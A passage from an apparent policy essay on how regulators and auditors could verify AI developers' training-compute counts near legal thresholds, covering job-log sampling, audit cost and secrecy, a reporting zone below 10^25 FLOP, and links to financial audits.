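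Outside confirmation may also cover less of the industry over time. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). An auditor would have to rely on chip purchases, electricity bills and inspections there instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that rules for cloud providers should also apply to an AI company's own data centers, so that the company can't avoid them by treating its compute use as internal. That would preserve the records, though the company would be confirming its own figures.

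### Secrecy, skill and cost

A job log would reveal what a developer is working on and how, and the developer has good reason to keep that from competitors. Casper and colleagues accept that detailed reports to regulators create security risks as well as paperwork. Accounting usually handles this problem by having auditors read contracts and payroll records but publish only an opinion. A compute auditor could similarly examine 47 jobs on the developer's premises and send the regulator only the totals, the number of errors and the disputed cases.

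Technical methods might eventually reduce how much even the auditor has to see. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that protected sections of a chip could let a developer prove facts about a job without revealing its code or data, though this would need more development.

The objection about skill is harder to answer. An accountant can recognize an advertising bill, but may not be able to tell whether an experiment fed into model D. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US has no system for accrediting outside auditors of chip exports, and there is no established profession of compute auditors either. Audit teams would need machine learning engineers, many of whom work for the developers or may want to. Rules based on where a job's output went would be easier to audit than rules based on the job's purpose. Nobody can say what share of mislabeled jobs auditors would catch until someone tests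 them on jobs whose correct labels are already known.

The audit burden looks manageable for the few developers near a threshold. If each draw took one person a day, 47 draws would take less than ten working weeks, a small effort next to training a model for at least $100 million. The number of draws does not grow with the number of jobs. Keeping good records would probably cost the developer more than the audit, but it already needs many of those records to manage its chips and divide its compute bill.

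Too few models fall near a threshold for a bunching test like the one on Chinese manufacturers, so regulators cannot use statistics to estimate how common relabeling is. But with so few models, they could examine every one that a developer reports as slightly below the threshold.

### Duties already in law

The European Commission could use its existing powers to ask for a compute ledger and trace a sample of jobs. To learn which models to examine, it could set a reporting zone below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, where developers now send it nothing. A natural place for the zone to begin would be about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because a model with that estimate could already have crossed the threshold if the margin of error is 30 percent.

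Neither California's nor New York's law requires an independent auditor to check a compute count. California's Department of Technology could recommend a ledger with chip-hours confirmed by an outside party when it reviews the state law's definitions each year. New York's new office might be able to require such a ledger by rule.

Financial audits could cover some of the checks. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). A listed developer's auditor has to be satisfied with how the company divides its compute bill between cost of revenue and research, because the division changes the gross margin. To test it, the auditor has to examine records of who used the chips. The same records would support the reconciliation to total chip-hours and the comparison of inference between the two reports.

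The auditor has no such reason to examine the boundary between training and research, and the audit opinion does not cover a compute count. Lawmakers would have to create a duty to check both. They could follow IFRS 18, which requires an audited note on companies' own profit measures, and require a similar audited note for any model near a threshold. The note would give the compute count, the definitions behind it and a reconciliation to the developer's total chip-hours.
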